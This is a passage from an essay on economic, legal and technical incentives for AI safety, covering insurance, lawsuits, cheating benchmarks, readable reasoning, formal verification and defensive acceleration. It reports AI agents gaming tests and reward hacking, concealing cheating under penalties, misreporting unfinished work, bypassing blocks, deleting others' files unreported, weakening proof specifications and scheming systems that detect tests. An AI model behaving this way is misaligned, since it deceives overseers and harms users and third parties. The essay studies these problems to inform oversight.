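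Customers valued the result so much that all the leading developers adopted the method without needing to be persuaded that AI was dangerous. These included some developers that seemed to care little about alignment.

A commenter objected that the people who rate answers in this training usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the model would probably be at least as capable if they rewarded only helpfulness. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 like this before release. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested it, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that model to the public, so teaching it to refuse was good business, but the refusals didn't make it more capable. The historical case therefore combines a large gain from following instructions with a small loss from refusing, which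 companies accepted to avoid a scandal.

Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment could have gone elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $10 million on alignment raises revenue by $12 million, while spending it on coding ability would raise revenue by $20 million. The alignment work pays for itself, but a racing company will still choose coding. The reply was that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each technique.

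The most serious objection is that a negative alignment tax on today's products may not carry over to later systems. Even if alignment research improved every product a company sells, a safe system that transforms the world might take three years to build and a dangerous one only two. A company racing towards such a system would gain a year by skipping the safe version. The essay's defenders accepted this. They were arguing for techniques that would make the safe system itself more capable, an idea they described as fairly speculative.

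OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a more recent example in the essay. It solved harder problems than earlier models and did about four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. But tests by Huang and colleagues showed that reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe.

A slightly different idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align very advanced AI and also to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. The definition depends on profit rather than capability, so teaching GPT-4 to refuse some requests counts as a windfall even if it made the model no more capable. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is another example. Its software breaks a research question into small steps that a person can check, much as scientists do in a systematic review. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they pay for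 being able to check the work as much as for the answers.

People who favour looking for windfalls argue that companies can only adopt the ones they know about, so researchers who find and advertise them could change what companies do without changing what companies want. The short time horizon limits this approach, because a method that would take two years to benefit a company doesn't count as a windfall.

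Safety methods that improve products can also raise the performance developers can achieve and leave room for more risk. Training on human feedback helped make chatbots popular, which brought more money and competitors into the race. Most alignment researchers seem willing to accept this. In a survey of more than 100 of them reported in the essay, about 70% disagreed with the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

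### Insurers and courts

If a safer product doesn't sell better by itself, insurers could still charge more to cover an unsafe one. They already charge risky drivers more, and *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that they similarly reward careful AI companies with lower premiums. Fortune (2025) reported a similar argument from Rune Kvist of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Kvist thought regulation was hard to get right and AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary promises, so insurance could add a third kind of pressure.

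AIUC modeled its certificate on SOC 2, a security standard that start-ups use to reassure business customers. Large companies can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't have such a certificate, so it can work as a procurement rule without government involvement. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to qualify for AIUC's insurance. The tests simulate documented failures, such as invented facts and hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

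Most of the insurance industry has instead been moving toward excluding AI from coverage. Standard policy wording in the United States often comes from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three clauses that ISO has written for insurers that don't want to cover generative AI. The insurer Berkley has its own, broader exclusion.

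| Clause | Policy it changes | What the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
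| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims from using or developing AI, including failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI |

LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that by July 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and a lawyer who expected rapid adoption also thought competition for customers might hold some insurers back.

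An insurance exclusion is a poor incentive because it applies to careful and careless developers alike. But a business without cover bears its own losses, so it has more reason to choose its AI supplier carefully.

Older policies that don't mention AI give even less incentive for safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC report whose co-authors include Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies (reported by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells specialist cover, so it gains if people believe this estimate. But the way insurers price ordinary technology policies supports the point about weak incentives. Insurers base these premiums on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*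 found no assessment of how the model behaves. A company whose agents cheat constantly can therefore pay the same premium as one whose agents almost never do.

Specialist policies come closer to the theory, but they are small. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million. AIUC's report describes a hypothetical severe AI event with direct losses of about $100 billion. A safety method that made that event one percentage point less likely would save society $1 billion on average, but an insurer that would pay out at most $50 million would save only $500,000, so it would have no reason to offer a larger discount. Insurance would offer no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that killed most people, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

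Insurers also struggle to tell good AI from bad. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* recounts how OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It also describes how hard it was to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover, though people in the industry expected standard approaches to take some time to develop.

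Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI search summaries. In May 2025, a US court let a discrimination case over Workday's hiring software proceed as a nationwide collective action, without ruling on whether Workday was liable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, creates further liability that most small firms' insurance doesn't cover, according to Insure Your Agent.

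The number of AI lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that Insurance Journal cites. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, mostly about privacy and misuse of personal data, 10.2%. These cases give developers a reason to guard against the kinds of harm that have already happened to someone who can sue, but little reason to prevent a system from escaping human control. In the Air Canada case, the airline paid rather than the company that made the model, so the penalty would affect the developer only if the airline changed supplier or demanded something better.

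### Giving the method away

A developer can make safety easy for its rivals to adopt, even if it can't make them want it. Training with human feedback spread this way. OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods, and competitors copied them.

The method, which alignment researchers developed, has spread to China without a cross-border safety agreement. Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, used models to score its agents' behaviour when it trained Kimi K2.5, according to its technical report, quoted under *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. It tuned the scoring models to values it considered "critical to user experiences", such as helpfulness and relevance. But Moonshot's examples are all about pleasing users, and a rival that copies a safety technique can use it for any goal.

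Chinese developers also have their own reasons to stop agents from cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. A team with that problem would presumably welcome a fix that worked, no matter who published it.

Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, and the company has published some remedies. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three that helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut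 is allowed. The model may still take the shortcut, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. This requires only a few sentences of instructions, so even a company in a hurry could use it. However, developers rarely publish this much detail about their training, so outsiders can't tell how many of Anthropic's rivals have tried it.

The adoption of shared tests is easier to trace. Anthropic publicly released Petri, a tool that uses AI models to simulate situations in which another model might misbehave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then used it to test an OpenAI model before release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers, took part in the same METR assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could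 start operating without permission, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

The safety methods that competitors would adopt most eagerly are those that also improve products. Companies have the most reason to keep these methods secret, because publishing them gives up a commercial advantage. If a method only makes systems safer, the company that discovers it loses little by publishing it and benefits when its rivals become less dangerous.

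In the Plan C roadmap, their supplement to *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and a co-author expect rivals that are racing hard to adopt a leader's alignment solution only if its alignment tax (the extra resources and lost performance that come with using it) is low. Many different actors would then have aligned systems. If the tax stays high, the rivals will probably build systems that nobody controls. Sharing the solution freely saves rivals the work of inventing one, but they still bear the alignment tax when they use it.

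### What the cheating scores show about demand

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that allows a rough check on whether the market rewards safety. One of the tests, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested each of 20 models on 25 scenarios and ran every variant five times. An agent cheated if it fooled the scoring system, reached a goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

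| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
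| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell some of the most capable models available, so a developer can make this kind of cheating rare and still compete.

The spread is much weaker evidence of what customers want. Nobody could have used the tracker to choose among these models before December, and it has no data on sales or prices. OpenAI had other reasons to act, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to do well on a test. More capable models may also cheat less because they can do more of the tasks honestly.

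Google's results make an explanation based on demand look even weaker. Its models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a gap of 55 percentage points, compared with 62 points for the whole list, even though they share one company's reputation and legal department. The newer Gemini 4 models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5. Developers may have been responding to complaints or just have learned how to train agents better.

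Models from Nvidia and from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If publishing remedies were enough to spread them, these developers should have been able to catch up. They may still do so, since some of the remedies are recent. So far, though, open-weight developers have copied the method that made chatbots useful much more thoroughly than whatever keeps agents from cheating.

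The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. Attackers who had 15 attempts against one Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, with its cybersecurity filters switched off, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Less than two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed a great deal, or the two tests may measure different behaviours.

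Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't easily train their models to pass them. If customers care about cheating, then during 2027 developers with high cheating rates on the tracker should either lose business customers to equally capable rivals with similar prices or bring their rates down unusually fast.

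### Failures that customers don't see

Customers already bear some of the cost of misbehaving agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want* draws on more than 3,000 examples of cheating in real use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. Customers will pay to avoid the failures they notice, but the failures that worry safety researchers most are rare, hidden, or harmful to somebody else.

Suppose an agent fails visibly in 4% of sessions and catastrophically in one in a million. A business that runs 10,000 sessions will see about 400 visible failures but has only a 1% chance of seeing a catastrophic one. It will press its supplier hard about the visible failures and may never learn that the agent can fail catastrophically.

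One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows how the harm can fall on people other than the user. Someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion. The person who asked gets the space and has no complaint.

Markets can reward cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold. A customer who compared the models by their scores would have favoured some of the models that cheated most.

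When developers respond to a problem, they may remove its signs without fixing its cause. Strict instructions against cheating lowered its rate in Kouremetis's tests from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating took a different form, and four models cheated more. Intelligibberish's *Punish an AI for Cheating and It Learns to Hide* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which penalties for visible signs of cheating taught models to conceal it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes convince reviewers that unfinished work is complete, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for that exact kind of cheating. Customers who judge agents by the agents' own reports of their work will tend to buy the agent with the most convincing reports.

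This makes a low cheating score hard to interpret. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* worried that Anthropic's models still cheated in ways that were harder to spot, and wanted outsiders to confirm that the company wasn't training against its own tests. Cotra (2026) raised the same doubt about the whole industry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that when companies publish alignment test results, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests.

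Visible cheating and hidden misalignment can share a cause. In Anthropic's experiments, learning to cheat led models to sabotage and deception, so a company that stops its agents from learning to cheat in order to please customers may also prevent something much worse. The link isn't universal. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without the worst of these effects. Customers would also never ask for inoculation prompting, which can prevent hidden misalignment while leaving in place the cheating they notice. A company's reason for using it would have to be that it costs almost nothing.

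Another reply is that as agents take on longer work, customers will come to want more of what safety researchers want. The losses so far have been small partly because the jobs were small. A business that hands an agent a month of research needs to know whether the results are real, and the careful company in Greenblatt's Plan C needs the same from the AI systems that do its safety research. Customers who want honest reports on work that is hard to check could therefore pay for some of what a handoff requires. They still wouldn't pay for protection against a system that did excellent work for years while waiting for an opportunity.

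Public tests can also reveal hidden failures to buyers, as long as someone knows what to test for. They help with habits like the one behind the deleted file, which show up in ordinary scenarios, but are least useful against a scheming system that recognises the tests.

### Readable reasoning

Developers have reasoning models write their steps in ordinary language because this produces better answers. As a side effect, people and monitoring software can read much of a model's reasoning, which is one of the most useful safety features of current AI systems.

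Reading models' reasoning has helped considerably in detecting cheating. MIRI quotes OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" while deciding to cheat during training. AISI searched for cheating with an automated monitor that reads both a model's reasoning and its actions, though it can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that when testers asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was more informative than those answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about a forbidden action before taking it, and another that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

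Readable reasoning spread because it was profitable, and no agreement stops companies from dropping it if another design becomes more profitable. A model could instead do its intermediate work in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which might be faster because it wouldn't have to put every step into words. If that design needed only half the computing power for the same work, keeping readable reasoning would mean an alignment tax of 100%, equivalent to a six-month delay by the earlier conversion, and few racing companies would accept that alone.

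Safety researchers could try to keep readable designs competitive by making them faster, which they could do without anyone's consent. Large customers and insurers might help too. Insurers find agents hard to price partly because they can't reconstruct what an agent did and why, and a readable record of its reasoning would give them some of that information. If either group began to insist on such records, a developer that switched to an unreadable design would have to weigh the lost sales against the gain in speed.

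## Proofs and tests that anyone can check cheaply

An AI agent's account of its own work is only as reliable as the agent. Customers, insurers and regulators would be better off with evidence that holds up even if its producer is careless or dishonest. Such evidence exists for some kinds of work because answers that are hard to find can be easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing anything about who found them.

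Similarly, a researcher may search for months for an input that crashes a program, but anyone can then run the program on that input and watch it crash. Showing that no input will crash the program requires a proof. In formal verification, people or AI systems write a proof, which a computer can check, that a program meets an exact description of what it should do. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because their tendency to make things up does no harm here. A small checking program rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

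### A proof that decompression works

Compression software makes files smaller, and decompressing a file should return exactly what went in. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program that comes with a proof of this property. Its developers use Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for checking proofs. The work has four parts:

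1. The specification states what must be true. Here, for any data x and any compression setting k, decompress(compress(x, k)) = x.
2. The program contains the instructions for compressing and decompressing.
3. The proof shows that the program meets the specification.
4. The checker, or kernel, goes through the proof one step at a time and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

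A much simpler compressor shows what such a proof is like. It replaces each run of identical letters with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes "a3b1". Empty data comes back as empty data. Now suppose that any data with n runs comes back correctly. Data with one more run produces one more pair, such as "c4", which the decompressor turns back into "cccc", and the rest comes back correctly by assumption. So data with one run comes back correctly, then data with two, and so on. Testing can't establish this for all data, because there are 2⁸⁰ different ten-byte files alone, and trying a billion of them a second would take about 38 million years.

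The proof shows only that the program meets the specification. A program that left every file at its original size would also pass, because the formula doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. Lorica describes a coding agent that exploited a similar gap in a set of tests. It made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the tests didn't catch it.

### From 25 person-years to a few weeks

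For years the standard example of formal verification was seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls access to everything else in the computer. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, reports that it verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. People wrote the proof by hand, and it ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 per verified line of code. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and tools.

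microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 project, put the cost well below that of other highly reliable software, but still at two to three times that of ordinary software. Most software projects concluded that they couldn't earn that back, as Tweag (2026) notes.

AI has quickly become better at formal verification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs along with proofs that the programs met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically; 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

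The projects of 2026 were far larger. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the start-up Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At the seL4 team's pace of 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, that would have taken 22,500 person-years, though people would surely have found shorter proofs.

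The libraries' proofs also establish much less than seL4's. The seL4 proof shows that the verified code does exactly what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved only that the programs would exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor. The libraries may have other bugs. Still, the project took only a few weeks.

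Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification for translating material between proof languages. At that rate, seL4's 25 person-years would shrink to about 26 days. But Theorem sells verification and measured a different task, so this is only a guess at what might be possible.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the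 code didn't state the main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who heard only that the work came with a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covered the main result.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, describes how AI makes this problem worse. Proving something about a program requires a mathematical model of it, and the model may not match the real code. When researchers asked Claude to model part of etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced a specification from the paper that introduced the underlying method. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

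The specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In one test, researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement could be proved even though the original claim was false. Training that rewards an AI system for finished proofs encourages such errors, because weakening the specification is often easier than fixing the program.

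People therefore still have to read the specification and the model, but these can be much shorter than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to verify key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read the trusted lines in 130 hours, while the whole proof would take 16 years of full-time work.

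Verifying machine code instead of source code removes the need to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this for Signal. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof covering everything a Linux program does on x86 processors, which are very common and unusually difficult to model. However, Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux still have to be right.

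Even the checker can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because a flaw in its kernel allowed a proof of any statement. Lean's developers fixed the flaw an hour after receiving the report, according to the account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker didn't share the flaw, but Lean (2026) warned that a single proof could exploit both the flaw and an unrelated bug in the second checker, as Kumar had demonstrated. Using two checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against an AI system that searches for flaws in both.

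### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach from programs to the effects AI systems have on the world. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to what it does.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't.

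For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would cover how power lines, generators and demand behave. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within certain limits, and the verifier might show that the chance of the frequency going outside them in any year is below one in a million. The world model can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the specification is met. Where the model is uncertain, it should if possible allow for more than could really happen.

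The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If ε is the verifier's limit and δ is the chance that the world model omits something important, then

actual risk ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the world model, and a better proof won't reduce it. Engineers understand grids well enough to make δ fairly small. That would be harder for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because its world model would have to predict how people respond to persuasion. Its specification would also need an exact definition of harm or deception, which nobody has.

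The British research agency ARIA backed the idea with its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. In early 2024 the programme planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple explaining that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the same abilities.

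In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The remaining work is the part that needs the least coordination, because any organisation can install verified software by itself, whereas a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose developers agree to use it.

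This narrower work also avoids much of the difficulty with specifications, because a property such as "no input makes this program overwrite the wrong memory" is exact and worth knowing. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The programme also aims to verify some systems that contain neural networks. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a machine a number, a little like energy, that falls until the machine settles. AI finds the function, which is the hard part, and a small checker confirms that the number always falls.

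A valid proof also holds no matter who wrote it, so the careful company in Greenblatt's Plan C could accept verified code from an AI system it suspected of scheming, provided that people had checked the specification. It couldn't accept the same system's alignment research on that basis, because nobody can yet write a formula for "this training method makes models honest". Proofs would therefore make some of the labour in Plan C safer to use, but not the alignment research, which matters most for the handoff.

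### What tests can rule out

Most evidence about AI systems comes from behavioural tests, in which a tester puts a system in a situation and records what it does. The tester needs only the situation and a way to recognise bad behaviour, not a model of the world. When a test reveals a flaw, the result is as easy to check as a proof, and easier to understand. Keles trusts a bug report more than an announcement that a program is formally verified, because people can read the report and see what went wrong.

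A clean test result is harder to interpret than a failure. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, says that testers can never be sure they have found every problem. Random tests can still put a likely upper limit on how often a system fails. If it fails in a fraction p of situations, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A hundred random tests with no failures therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests. At a hypothetical 10 cents per test, that would cost $300,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

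But the formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. A scheming system that recognises tests can behave well in all three million and badly afterwards. An honest system may fail in a situation no tester imagined, such as its first chance to copy itself onto another company's computers. More tests of the same kind don't help with either problem.

Tests and proofs work well together on ordinary software. seL4's developers still test their kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some code behaves correctly. They also cite researchers who used six years of processor time to test CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. It was the only compiler in which the researchers couldn't find errors that produced wrong code. These tests are good evidence that a proof about a carefully reviewed specification works in practice.

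### Whether racing developers would bother, and who could check

Developers already test their systems to find out whether their products work, and adding safety tests takes comparatively little effort. Fixing the problems those tests reveal takes longer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad result can sometimes stop a release, even in a race.

Proofs may also appeal to companies in a hurry. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discussed with Lorica how proofs could speed up programming. An AI agent could rewrite a program freely, because the checker would reject any version that no longer met the specification. ARIA also expected AI companies to want proof problems for training, since a checker that demands correctness in every case is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Both benefits count as extra profit in the adoption rule, and they help explain why Anthropic and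 Google DeepMind did so much verification in 2026 though no law required it. But those projects covered other people's software, so they don't show that a company would delay its own release until it had proofs for the systems that run and monitor its AI. Training on proofs may also make models more capable in general, which would give even a reckless company room to take more risk.

In principle, anyone can check a published proof. Anthropic released some of its material on the 123 libraries and invited others to verify it, and Google DeepMind published its Signal proofs. Size is sometimes an obstacle. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A university or a government could rent such a machine. People who can judge specifications are harder to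 find, and Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. An outsider also needs to know that the company runs the software the proof describes, a problem that comes up again in checking whether rivals keep an agreement.

Behavioural tests require access to the AI system. Outsiders can test anything a company sells, and can examine open-weight models as closely as they like, but they need the company's permission to test a system it uses only internally. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would have that permission as long as the companies choose to give it.

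Gray Swan can't publish its test questions without spoiling them, so outsiders have to take its scores partly on trust. Publishing a specification doesn't make it less useful, because a developer trying to satisfy it has to do so for every input.

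## Defences that one actor can build alone

A verified program resists attack regardless of who the attacker is or which AI system they use. Air filters and hospital backup generators also help regardless of who is behind an attack. These defences reduce the damage that a reckless developer or a criminal with a powerful model can do, though they don't make AI itself safer. The owner of a building or network can often install them without the consent of any developer, competitor or foreign government.

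### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). It means building technology faster, favouring inventions that protect people over inventions that help someone attack them, and spreading the resulting power widely. Buterin's examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and stronger computer security.

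Buterin thinks each part of the idea is necessary. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who takes power permanently. If defence is centrally controlled, everyone is exposed to the controllers' mistakes, such as the World Health Organization's long refusal to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Slowing all technology down is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin therefore wants technology that keeps people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

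The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expected human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. They argued nobody could build enough defences in that time, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin mostly accepted this, and proposed making people legally liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks. That would give owners a reason to improve security. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless major international bodies approved them every week. So although d/acc needs no treaty when progress is slow, its inventor would want something very like one in a fast race.

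*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects instead that the approach depends on inventors choosing to build only defensive technology and on their peers admiring them for it, while in practice incentives often shape culture. This is less of a problem where defence is profitable. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's original essay.

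### Adapting to AI that already exists

Most AI safety measures change which capabilities developers create or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that these measures become harder to apply as the cost of developing AI falls. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing power. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop would cost $1 million six years later, and no government could keep track of everyone with $1 million.

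Social adaptation means reducing the harm from a given AI capability once people have access to it. Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which could work as follows against criminals who use AI to attack a power grid:

- Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt an attack, for example because they expect the police to catch them.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example because the grid operator has already repaired its software.
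- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through backup power in hospitals.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If avoidance prevents 30% of attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedy reduces the damage from each successful attack by 40%, the remaining harm is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% of what it would have been. Each measure is mediocre on its own, and the police, the grid operator and the hospitals can each act without waiting for the others.

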